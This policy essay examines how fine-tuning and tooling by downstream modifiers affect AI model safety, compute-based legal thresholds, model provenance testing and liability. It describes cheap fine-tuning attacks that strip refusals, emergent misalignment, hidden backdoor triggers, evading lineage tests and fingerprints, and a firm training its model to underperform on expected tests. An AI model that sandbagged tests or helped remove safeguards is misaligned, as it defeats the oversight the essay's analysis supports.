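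A company with no bad intentions can weaken a model's protections by adapting it. Whether it does depends largely on how the original developer built those protections, and the adaptation uses the same computing power either way.

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and cost less than $100 at the assumed price. It used 1.3×10^19 FLOP according to the formula, or about 6×10^19 when calculated from the chips' running time. The attackers used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. They would have needed 600 times as many to reach the Commission's one-third threshold.

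The results come from small models and from multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard version of the test, so O'Brien and colleagues used stricter subsets. OpenAI tried a milder measure, halving the biology-related data in gpt-oss's early training, and found that the model still performed about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on all of it. Removing half the data on a subject may leave enough to learn from while removing nearly all of it does not, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

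The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which matters for integrators because a search tool might supply it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with such information in the prompt.

### Tools use no training compute at all

Firm C's change to Firm A's model counts as zero under every compute rule, because Firm C trained nothing. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, as evidence that modifiers can raise a model's abilities.

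Later research has measured the effect of tools and scaffolding in more detail, with mixed results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of general-purpose assistants, describes it as conventional wisdom that the choice of scaffold meaningfully affects performance. It also cites a large study by Gringras (2026), which tested six leading models in four set-ups and found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores when the question format stayed the same. A scaffold may therefore change how much a model can do without much effect on its safety scores.

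*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which evaluators removed some of the tools that two models used in hacking tests, including those for running Python and system commands. Scores fell only slightly because the models found other ways to do the same things, although they used more tokens. Wider access to tools still seemed to improve performance. The evaluators thought the restrictions were too mild and suggested blocking Python altogether next time.

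A tool's value also depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their biology model's improvement to removing its refusals and to web browsing. In the hacking tests, the model did not try the browser 74 percent of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. If Firm C connects a search engine to Firm A's model, the danger could rise a lot or not at all, and knowing the amount of compute used would not help determine which.

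### How many modifications cross the lines

Most modifiers do not publish their compute, but the Commission's guidelines give a way to estimate it from the hardware. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their running time, their maximum speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In the Commission's worked example, an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its maximum speed performs about 1.8×10^18 FLOP an hour, which costs $1.80 at the assumed price.

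*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an example of a small modification. An AI agent gets an untuned model and 10 hours on a single H100, about 1.8×10^19 FLOP, to improve the model's score on a chosen task. The agent writes the code, finds the data and runs the training itself, so the modifier need not be an expert.

| Modification or cutoff | Compute (FLOP) | Cost at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad advice, as in Wang and colleagues, on a model the size of Firm A's | 1.8×10^19 | $18 |
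| 10 hours on one chip, as in *PostTrainBench* | 1.8×10^19 | $18 |
| Fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues | 1.3–6×10^19 | $13–60 |
| *EU fallback line for an ordinary model* | 3.3×10^22 | $33,000 |
| Adversary imagined by Wallace and colleagues | 10^24 to just under 10^25 | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| *EU fallback line for a model with systemic risk* | 3.3×10^24 | $3.3 million |
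| *SB 1047 line for a new covered model* | 3×10^25 | $30 million |
| *EU one-third line for Firm A's model* | 6.7×10^25 | $67 million |
| *SB 53 line, if only a firm's own compute counts* | 10^26 | $100 million |

*Estimated size of some modifications, with the legal cutoffs in italics.*

SB 1047 would have treated none of these modifiers as developers. OpenAI's imagined adversary would not have qualified because its seven-figure budget is below the bill's $10 million minimum, however cheap computing becomes. If someone had made that kind of change to a covered model, the result would have fallen into the same gap as B1's.

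In Europe, whether a modifier crosses the one-third line depends on how much compute the original model took to train. An adversary with $1 million can cross it if the original took less than 3×10^24 FLOP, and one with nearly $10 million can if it took less than about 3×10^25. A company with no bad intentions could also cross it by running a long reinforcement-learning programme on somebody else's mid-sized model. Most ordinary fine-tuning stays far below the line. The fallback line for ordinary models, which applies when the original's compute is unknown, is much lower, and many start-ups can afford the $33,000 needed to reach it. The number of new providers in Europe is probably small, as the Commission accepts, but it depends partly on how many original developers keep their compute secret.

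California's number is probably close to zero if SB 53 does not count the original developer's compute toward a modifier's total, but it could be very large if it does.

In that case it matters whether any open-weight model has passed 10^26 FLOP, which is uncertain because developers need not publish their compute. The longest training run among the Commission's examples used 36 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, a model trained on that many tokens would need to use about 460 billion weights for each token to reach 10^26 FLOP. Some very large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which lowers their training compute. Epoch AI reports a four-month gap in ability between open-weight and closed models, which might suggest that their compute is similar. But a developer can also close the gap by distilling a stronger model, whose training compute does not count toward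 the new model's total.

Fine-tuning on the original developer's servers could bring closed models into the count too.

### Whether modifiers could test for danger instead

Compute still has practical advantages as a measure, because a firm can predict its own use and its bills provide some evidence afterwards. A $30 million training run is a deliberate investment, so it makes sense for somebody to examine the result of a run that large. A small run, however, is no evidence that a change is safe. The experiments with bad advice and biology text used too little compute for any workable cutoff to catch, since a cutoff of $18 would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

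The alternative is to make modifiers test their models. This looks practical for changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues needed only 44 questions, and Askin and colleagues used 240 prompts covering 29 subjects, with another AI model grading the answers. A small firm could put the same questions to the original model and its own version and compare the answers. It should vary the tasks as well as the subjects, since misalignment spreads unevenly across both. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. If that holds up, original developers could tell modifiers which questions to test.

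Testing for dangerous abilities is much harder. For one of its four biology tests, OpenAI had experts write 52 laboratory protocols that nobody could find online, then had 12 people with relevant doctorates answer questions about them for comparison. Some of its tests still had margins of error several points wide, and Wallace and colleagues sometimes could not tell whether two models differed. B1 could not run tests like these for a $1 million project, let alone an $18 one. Public multiple-choice tests cost little to run, but they have the weaknesses that O'Brien and colleagues had to work around.

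A modifier could hire outside testers, but the Commission says that outside testing is still developing and that its methods may be inconsistent at first, which it plans to take into account in enforcement. Published results for the original model are not a safe substitute either. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* summarises an audit of 4,766 papers by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), which found that the typical paper's results were 10.85 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index. That is more than the average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models.

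A testing duty would also do little about a modifier who wants the model to be dangerous. If B1 removed the refusals on purpose, a test would only confirm that it had succeeded. An honest modifier can run the cheap comparison, but someone with money and expertise has to find out in advance what a determined modifier could do. For a model that cost $200 million, that is most likely Firm A, which can run the attack on its own model before anyone else has the weights.

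## Can a harmful model be traced back to the model it was made from?

After a disaster, somebody has to show that the harmful model was made from Firm A's. The AI Office cannot apply its one-third test until it knows which model a modifier started from, and a patient cannot sue Firm A as a component maker without proof that Firm A's model was the component. If B1 deletes Firm A's name from the files and claims to have trained the model itself, B1 alone appears responsible for the harm.

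Every technical test of ancestry needs a suspect model to examine, so investigators also have to find the harmful model. That may be impossible if a criminal ran it on a private computer and then wiped the disk.

### SB 1047's duty to make harm traceable

SB 1047 would have required Firm A, before releasing a model, to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harms, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the model or derivative responsible. The California Legislature did not specify a method. Firm A might have put a hidden mark in the weights or, for a model on its own servers, logged what customers did with it.

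The word "them" refers to the models, so Firm A had to make an act traceable to a model, which is easier than identifying the person running it. The bill did not require B2 to preserve a mark that Firm A had planted.

The bill also required anyone operating a large computing cluster to collect the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. B3's run would have been large enough, but B1's would not. SB 53 contains neither requirement.

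### What modifiers declare

Without such duties, the main public evidence is what modifiers choose to disclose. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can add a tag naming its parent. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the tags and documentation for all 1.86 million models in a snapshot of the site, then built family trees by linking each child to its declared parent. The tags also show how the uploader made the child. Common methods are fine-tuning, merging, quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware) and adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights).

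One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, but only two of them have children of their own. A few trees on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep, but long chains are rare. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and its fine-tuned child, but only 10,965 chains of three such links. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7 percent of Hugging Face downloads go to models that have been modified two or more times. An investigator with accurate records would therefore usually have only a step or two to trace.

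The records get less accurate with each step. The licence changed in about 15 percent of the parent-child links that Laufer and colleagues examined, usually from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When a Gemma derivative's licence changed, it most often became one of two standard licences without those conditions. A parent's documentation page was on average about twice as long as its child's, and the wording of about 30 percent of derivative models' pages suggested that software had written them. Firm C could easily build on a distant descendant of Firm A's model without seeing Firm A's safety warnings.

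Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that people declared. If B1 omits the tag, its model appears to be the start of a new family, and every model made from it also loses its connection to Firm A. People who have broken a licence or stripped out safeguards have the most reason to hide the parent, so the missing links are probably not a random sample. Nobody has to verify a tag, so someone could also name a famous parent to attract downloads.

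### Comparing weights

If investigators have the weights of both models, they can test whether the two share an origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed tests for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, based on the random numbers from which training begins. These numbers influence which of the thousands of units in each layer ends up doing which job. Two companies that trained the same kind of model on the same data would still have corresponding units in different positions. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights, so the units mostly stay where they were.

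The simpler test pairs the units in a layer of one model one-to-one with the most similar units in the same layer of the other. It then checks whether unit 1 is paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, so one can calculate how likely a given degree of order is to arise by chance. The test repeats this for every layer and combines the results.

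Zhu and colleagues tested it on all 210 pairs of 21 models that shared one design. It identified all 69 related pairs, and the probability of a chance match was too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, received 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5 percent of the amount used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. Measured by tokens, that is more than the one-third change at which the Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model. A modification can therefore be large enough to transfer responsibility in the EU without hiding where the model came from.

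B1 might claim that its model resembles Firm A's only because both companies trained on the same public text. Zhu and colleagues checked whether shared training data could cause a false match by training two models on the same data from different random starts. Their tests did not classify the two as related.

B1 could easily defeat the simpler test by reordering the units and their connections, which would leave the model's answers unchanged but scramble the pairing. Zhu and colleagues designed another test to withstand such reordering. In many models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and any reordering has to move both sets together. The test pairs the units once using each set and checks whether the two pairings agree. It separated the 69 related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones, but unlike the simpler test, it has no mathematical guarantee of how often it will be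 wrong. It also works between models of different designs and can show which layers came from where. For example, it traced the layers of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B to particular layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B.

Some other weight comparisons are less reliable. *SELF* (2025) reports that an earlier method missed some fine-tuned relatives of Llama 2, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that the same method's similarity scores dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models. Each paper proposes a replacement that did better in its own tests. Still, one negative result from a weight comparison is weak evidence that B1 trained its model from scratch.

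A positive result doesn't show which model, if either, was made from the other, because two models fine-tuned separately from the same parent also match. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) suggests a way to work out the path. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training data, and models later made from that model should inherit part of the increase. If a model gives unusually high probability to B1's private clinical notes, it was probably made from B1's version rather than directly from Firm A's.

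### Comparing outputs

Investigators may not be able to get the weights, especially if B1 sells access through an app. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the models' answers. It sends the same short, random prompts to Firm A's model and the suspect model, and records how often both produce the same next token. The prompts avoid well-known phrases such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

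Unrelated models also agree often, so the test needs a baseline. The testers send the prompts to several control models, which resemble Firm A's in purpose and ability but are known not to be ancestors of the suspect. They conclude that the suspect descends from Firm A's model only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose that B1's model agrees with Firm A's on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 350. The average agreement is 38.5 percent, and the test statistic is

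z = (0.42 − 0.35) / √(2 × 0.385 × 0.615 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2

A gap this large would arise by chance about 0.06 percent of the time if the true rates were equal, well below the usual 5 percent cutoff. The result depends heavily on the number of prompts.

| Prompts | Agreement with Firm A's model | Agreement with the closest control | Probability of such a gap by chance | Related, according to the test? |
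|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 35% | 15% | No |
| 1,000 | 42% | 35% | 0.06% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 37% | 35% | 18% | No |
| 10,000 | 37% | 35% | 0.2% | Yes |

*Invented figures, with probabilities calculated from the formula above. With several controls, the test also applies a stricter limit to some of the comparisons.*

A two-point gap might exist only because Firm A and B1 trained on similar medical texts, and with 10,000 prompts the test would still flag the models as related. When Nikolić and colleagues added prompts, the test found more of the related pairs but also wrongly flagged more unrelated ones. With 3,000 prompts it found 80 to 90 percent of the related pairs, and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it flagged were correct. The study used more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to a model the size of Firm A's.

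The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, 55 percent of the flagged pairs were correct in one set of models, but fewer than 10 percent were correct in a more varied set. In court, an expert could produce a false match by choosing controls that are too unlike the suspect, or hide a real one by including a control that also descends from Firm A's model. Nikolić and colleagues can limit errors due to chance, but acknowledge that they can only estimate errors from the choice of controls by experiment. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this and similar methods for lacking rigorous statistical guarantees.

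The comparison can also fail because chat services usually wrap each message in a standard format before the model receives it. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, retested Nikolić's method on 770 pairs of models, using each model's recommended format. The method scored 0.556, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they sent plain text to every model, it scored 0.988. Investigators who can only use B1's app cannot remove the app's format.

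Stemma avoids much of this problem by using multiple-choice questions. A shared mistake is better evidence of descent than a shared correct answer, so Stemma looks for questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model does not. It then asks the suspect model 40 of them. Stemma found 87.8 percent of related pairs with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs. It found 93.5 percent in a separate set of tests that included added instructions, role-play and retrieved documents, the kinds of changes Firm C makes.

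### What a 1 percent error rate means

Whether a 1 percent false positive rate is low enough for a court depends on why investigators suspected the model. If Firm A tested all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, 1,000 of them were real descendants of its model, and Stemma's error rates held, it would find 878 descendants and wrongly flag about 18,600 other models. Fewer than 5 percent of its accusations would be right. If investigators instead tested a single model that was already 50 percent likely to be a descendant based on other evidence, a positive result would raise that probability to about 99 percent.

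The test is therefore much better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's scores as the only basis for attribution or enforcement, and recommend reading them alongside licences, documentation and development records.

They also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, as did Nikolić and colleagues in their main experiments. Most of Stemma's questions come from one public collection, so B1 could train its model to change its answers to that kind of question. A modifier who removed the refusals on purpose might well do this too.

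Researchers disagree on whether a distilled model is a relative of the original. Zhu and colleagues count it as independent because its training starts from its own random weights. Zhang and colleagues included distilled models among the relatives that Stemma should find, although their overall figure does not show how well it detected those specifically. If an output test linked Firm D's model to Firm A's while a weight test found no connection, distillation would be a plausible explanation. SB 53 does not count Firm D's model as a modified version of Firm A's, so a positive output test alone could suggest a legal relationship that does not exist.

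### Marks planted before release

Firm A could make its model easier to trace by planting a mark, usually an odd, prearranged reply to a secret prompt. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same reply, and *FPEdit* (2025) reports no false positives for its marks. Anyone who can send prompts to B1's model can check for the mark, but Firm A has to plant it before releasing the weights.

Whether a mark survives depends on how Firm A made it. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that modest fine-tuning completely erased one established type of mark and made another unreliable. Merging the marked model with one specialised in mathematics quickly erased both, while KinGuard's own marks survived merging almost perfectly. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marks survived quantisation and fine-tuning on general instructions and medical conversations. In FPEdit's tests, marks weakened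 as the unmarked model's share of the merged model grew. Researchers who propose a new mark naturally show it outperforming older ones, and few can anticipate every attack.

Relying on a secret prompt is a weakness in litigation. Once Firm A demonstrates the prompt in open court, other modifiers can train the reply out of their copies, and anyone can train it into an unrelated model to make that model look like Firm A's.

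### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A dispute in July 2025 shows that a public accusation can do little to settle whether one model was made from another. Huawei released the weights of a language model called Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. On 4 July an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that claimed an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reports a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how certain weights were distributed. HonestAGI's paper also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

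Huawei's research lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It said it had made important innovations in the design and trained the model on Huawei's own chips. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

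The copyright notice fits both accounts, because a company can reuse another's code for running a model and still train its own weights. The correlation is harder to explain without copying, but 0.927 is informative only when compared with the figures for models known to be unrelated. Similar training methods could also give two models similar distributions of weights without any copying. A unit-by-unit comparison like Zhu and colleagues' second test would be stronger evidence, and anyone could run one because both companies had published their weights.

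The accuser was anonymous, and The Decoder reports that the analysis disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survives. A court would want a named expert who could explain the method and answer questions about it.

The evidence is better for Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, because the test had a published method and a comparison group. Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B with Llama 2-70B, which has the same design, and again the probability of a chance match was too small for the computer to represent. For two other models of that design, the probabilities were 57 and 54 percent, as expected for unrelated models.

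Huawei wanted to show that its model was its own work. After an injury, B1 might want to show that its model came from Firm A's, so that it could blame Firm A. It could present its download records and training logs, which would be far better evidence than a statistical test. Firm A would then dispute the connection.

### From descent to cause

Even if everyone accepts that B1 made its model from Firm A's weights, Firm A's model may have played no material part in the harm, and any defect may have come from B1's changes.

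Weaknesses can pass from a model to versions made from it. The lineage-tree paper cites work by Tan and colleagues (2025) on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts developed against a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models did. A comparison with unrelated models would also improve the test that B1 could use after the insulin overdose. Investigators can give the same inputs to Firm A's original, B1's version and several unrelated models.

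| Models that misbehave | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Firm A's and B1's, but not the unrelated ones | B1's version inherited the fault |
| Only B1's | B1 introduced the fault, or exposed something that Firm A's training had suppressed |
| All of them | The weakness is common, so starting from Firm A's model may have made little difference |

The middle row is the difficult one. If B1 removed the refusals and somebody used the result to make a chemical weapon, the knowledge of chemistry might have come from Firm A's model even though the original would refuse the same request. Comparing the two models' responses would therefore not clear Firm A. Investigators could remove the original's refusals in some other way and test whether it can give the same help. They could also train an unrelated model of similar ability on B1's data. If that model became just as dangerous, the data would be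 the more likely source, as with the bad advice that misaligned several different models. If it did not, Firm A's model probably supplied something the other model lacked.

Investigators need a different method to find a hidden trigger, or backdoor. Somebody might have trained the model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase. According to the lineage-tree paper, a detection method by Zhong and Raghunathan (2026) needs the weights of the base model and works less well without them. Proof of descent is therefore useful even before anyone argues about blame, because investigators need to know which original to compare. They can download the original if its weights are open, but otherwise they need Firm A's cooperation or a court order. To repeat B1's fine-tuning, they also need B1's training data, which B1 may have deleted.

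## Where should responsibility pass from the first developer to the one who changed the model?

If Firm A concedes that B1 built its model from Firm A's weights, the remaining question is whether B1's change relieves Firm A of responsibility. Californians argued about this throughout 2024, mostly with open-weight models in mind.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case against SB 1047 in a *Fortune* commentary (2024). She objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable along with whoever misused its model, although no developer can predict every use. She argued that this would make developers defensive. She also thought the "kill switch" requirement, under which developers must be able to shut a model down, would make programmers hesitate to build on open-source models that might be deleted.

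Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, told Senator Wiener that his bill put "disproportionate obligations on model developers", according to GovTech. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, also objected to having to meet "standards that don't exist", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports. Meta probably can't stop people who download Llama from fine-tuning away its refusals, so Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concludes that the only way to comply might have been to keep the weights private. Start-ups feared that outcome, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

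Li thought the bill left too much responsibility with the original developer, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, thought it put too much on people who later modified the model. The firm told Wiener that in practice anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. That was wrong for most modifiers, because someone who made only a derivative was not a developer under the bill and had almost no duties.

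The kill switch was the easier problem to resolve. In a July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. The firm replied that the draft included that limit only for derivatives. The final text, as thezvi quotes it, added it for covered models too. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus made the same point to Li about open models that had left their developer's control, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the kill switch among the points opponents had misdescribed.

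The remaining duty, reasonable care, did extend to other people's versions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the bill encouraged original developers to reduce risks without unduly burdening open models. He pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and to the duties that covered only models under the developer's control.

thezvi made the stronger argument. If responsibility ended as soon as anybody fine-tuned a model, he wrote, there would be practically no rules for open models at all. A developer could add safeguards that satisfied the law, publish the weights, and owe nothing once the first downloader had stripped the safeguards out. The low cost of stripping a model makes this hard to dismiss. An exemption that anyone can trigger for a few dollars would cover nearly every open-weight release.

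The critics' best reply, made in the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, is that developers lose control of an open model by design once somebody downloads it. If no known safeguard survives fine-tuning, a court might decide that reasonable care meant never publishing a capable model, and the law would then effectively ban such releases even though legislators never voted for a ban.

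thezvi accepted that consequence for some models. In his account, a developer would be liable only if its own failure to take care had caused or materially enabled a harm that the criminal could not have done by other means. If a company could not release a model without being negligent in that sense, he thought it should wait until it could. Calvin told GovTech that a company imposing such a severe risk without good justification should be ready to take responsibility.

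Both sides expected the rule to stop some releases, but they disagreed about whether that was a drawback or the purpose. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can check how many it would have stopped. The AI Alliance itself said no openly available model had reached 10^26 FLOP at the time, so the argument was about future models. OpenAI's later tests on gpt-oss show that a developer can examine the most predictable changes and still release the model. But OpenAI is rich and its results were reassuring, whereas a company with alarming results would face the choice that Meta described.

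### Regulating modifiers, original developers or neither

Williams and colleagues considered the same problem in March 2025, mainly for the EU and the UK. They assumed that governments will regulate the original developers of powerful models in some way, and examined what to do about everyone else.

One difficulty is that many organisations modify models. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models went from more than 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Another is that a cheap change can improve a model a lot. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that most of the techniques they studied improved a model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. For Firm A's model, that would mean getting the benefit of 10^27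 FLOP for less than $2 million. These gains were measured on benchmarks, though, and a higher benchmark score may add little danger.

Williams and colleagues also found verified cases of harm by modifiers "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a harm.

One of three options is for a government to regulate modifiers directly, which would let it act against B1 itself. But the government would have to supervise thousands of firms, many of them small, and a modifier with limited access to the original model may not know what it has broken.

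A government could instead make original developers limit what modifiers do. Firm A might have to vet customers, watch for fine-tuning on weapons data, or block fine-tuning above some share of the original compute, such as 10 percent. It might also have to leave a "buffer", treating its model as somewhat more dangerous than the tests suggest because other people will improve it. Firm A could do most of this if customers fine-tuned on its servers. However, it might forbid useful changes out of caution, or keep long records of customers' activity. If the rule bound only the parent company, Firm A could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training.

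The third option is to leave regulation unchanged and either clarify how the law of damages applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance. That would cost little, and the law of damages can cover dangers that nobody has written a rule about. But that law applies only after somebody is hurt, and the victim has to prove carelessness by companies that know far more than she does.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance immediately, rules for original developers whenever a government regulates them at all, and rules for modifiers only if harm continues. They expect the rules for original developers to be necessary because modifiers can undo any protections the law requires. Original developers are also fewer and better funded, and several already monitor use and restrict fine-tuning.

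This is persuasive for models that run on a developer's own servers, but Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models. Firm A can't vet or monitor strangers who have the file, so its main obligations would be to test the model before publishing it, state which changes are unsafe, and perhaps decide not to publish. Meta's objection therefore applies to their proposal too.

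They also sketch a rule for modifiers that does not depend mainly on compute. It would apply to someone who changes an already regulated model and either knowingly makes significant changes to its safeguards or has another reason to believe the change creates an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement at high-risk tasks, or heavy use of compute. They suggest starting with a very high compute threshold, perhaps 10 percent of the one for regulating original developers.

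B1 would be covered because it removed the refusals on purpose. It would have to register and then show that it had added other safeguards or confined the model to a restricted environment, unless Firm A had already shown that its model was harmless even without safeguards. With California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the compute line would be 10^25, so B3 would probably also have to register. It could comply by showing that Norwegian lessons did not affect Firm A's safety case. Firm C would be covered if its tools made the model much better at something dangerous.

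That rule matches burden to danger better than SB 1047 did. However, it relies on modifiers to judge their own risks, and a malicious B1 would not register. A regulator could at least act against B1 for this failure before anyone was hurt.

### Five places to draw the line

Five dividing lines come up repeatedly in the laws and in these arguments, and they are easiest to compare using the same three cases. In the first, someone uses B1's stripped model to make a chemical weapon. In the second, B3's Norwegian training data mistranslates a safety term, so B3's model tells workers at a chemical plant to open a valve they should close. In the third, Firm C's agent shuts down an electricity grid, following a plan by Firm A's model.

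| Dividing line, used alone | B1's weapon | B3's mistranslation | C's blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute (a quarter or a third) | A | A | A |
| Change in dangerous capability | A or B1, depending on the baseline | A | C |
| Control of the weights | B1 | B3 | C, if it runs its own copy |
| Foreseeability of the change | A | B3 | A |
| Contribution to the harm | A and B1 | Mainly B3 | A and C |

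*Who answers for each accident.*

A share-of-compute rule depends on two numbers, and a firm that knows both can work out its position before it starts training. But the rule makes Firm A responsible for B3's mistranslation, which Firm A could not have prevented. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier can stop just below the threshold or organise its training to need less compute. It could also spend the money on better data. Firm A has an incentive to understate its own compute, because modifiers would then reach the threshold with less compute.

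Williams and colleagues consider a change in capability a good indicator of some risks. But somebody has to test the changed model, and can do so only once it exists. The tester also needs a baseline. B1's version is much more dangerous than Firm A's model as released, which refuses to help with weapons, but it can do nothing that Firm A's model couldn't do with its refusals removed. The choice of baseline decides who is responsible for the attack, so the statutes would need to specify it. A firm that wanted to avoid responsibility could choose easy tests, or train its model to do badly on the ones it expected.

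Control of the weights is the simplest test to apply, since investigators only need to find out who was running the model. It also places responsibility on a firm that can inspect the model or switch it off. Mozilla (2024) made a related request in its letter on SB 1047, asking lawmakers to allocate responsibility according to each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. But Firm A had complete control until it published the weights. If only present control counts, Firm A can end its responsibility by publishing them, which is the exemption thezvi objected to, or by transferring them to a shell company.

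Under a foreseeability test, Firm A stays responsible for the removal of refusals and for ordinary tools like Firm C's, but not for B3's mistranslation. To apply the test, a court has to work out what Firm A knew or should have known when it released the model, much as New York's first RAISE Act would have required. The test should depend on what a careful developer would have foreseen, because if it depended on what Firm A actually foresaw, Firm A could reduce its liability by not investigating the risks.

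Judging firms by their contribution to the harm gives the most sensible answers in the table and allows more than one firm to be responsible, but it requires the most evidence. Investigators must trace the model, compare it with its parent and work out what would have happened without each firm's contribution. B1 could make that harder by deleting its training data, and Firm A could claim that the criminal would otherwise have used another developer's open model. The test also cannot be used to decide in advance who should examine a model, because no harm has occurred yet.

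### Many small changes

Suppose the law uses the 25 percent threshold from SB 1047's June draft, which comes to 5×10^25 FLOP for Firm A's model. Five unrelated firms fine-tune the model, each starting from the previous firm's version and using 4×10^25 FLOP. Together they use 2×10^26 FLOP, as much as Firm A did, but none of them reaches the threshold.

If the firms had agreed to split the work, a court would probably treat them as one, as thezvi and Calvin expected. Unrelated firms have no such agreement, and SB 1047's August amendments even protected them by requiring one person to have done all the fine-tuning that counted.

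Firm A is still formally responsible, but it may have taken all reasonable care over the changes it could foresee. thezvi thought a cutoff set too high would matter little, because a court would see that the original developer had not materially enabled a heavily retrained model. That outcome protects Firm A but leaves nobody with a duty to examine the fifth version.

The obvious fix is to keep a running total of the compute used by successive modifiers. The second firm then brings the total to 8×10^25 FLOP and becomes responsible. If the count restarts from its version, which took 2.8×10^26 FLOP in all, the next threshold is 7×10^25, which the fourth firm crosses. The second and fourth firms then have a developer's duties and the other three have none, although all five did the same amount of work. A running total also needs records. Williams and colleagues point to EU food law, which requires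 each business to be able to identify its supplier and its customers. A modifier could record which model it started from and what it did, but could not list everyone who later downloaded the result.

### A modifier who cannot test or pay

A running total can also make the wrong person responsible. If earlier firms' changes had brought the total to just below the threshold, a student could cross it with a one-dollar training run. A rule that moves responsibility at the first change would likewise make every hobbyist who modifies a model responsible.

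Suppose that rule applies, and B1 is a ten-person start-up with $2 million in assets. The chemical attack kills 60 people, and a court awards $10 million for each death, or $600 million in total. B1 can pay a third of 1 percent of that. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Because B1 can lose at most $2 million, the threat of damages gives it little reason to spend more than that on precautions. It also could not run the expert biology tests that OpenAI ran. Firm A could run them but has less reason to, because its responsibility ends as soon as somebody changes the model.

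A law could require modifiers to carry insurance. But insurers would have to price a risk that nobody has measured, and people who anonymously upload models with the safeguards removed would not buy a policy.

### Sharing responsibility

Both failures come from assuming that only one firm can be responsible at a time. Firm A could instead remain responsible for the changes that a careful developer would expect, while each modifier became responsible for its own change, however small. Each firm would then answer for harm that its part materially contributed to.

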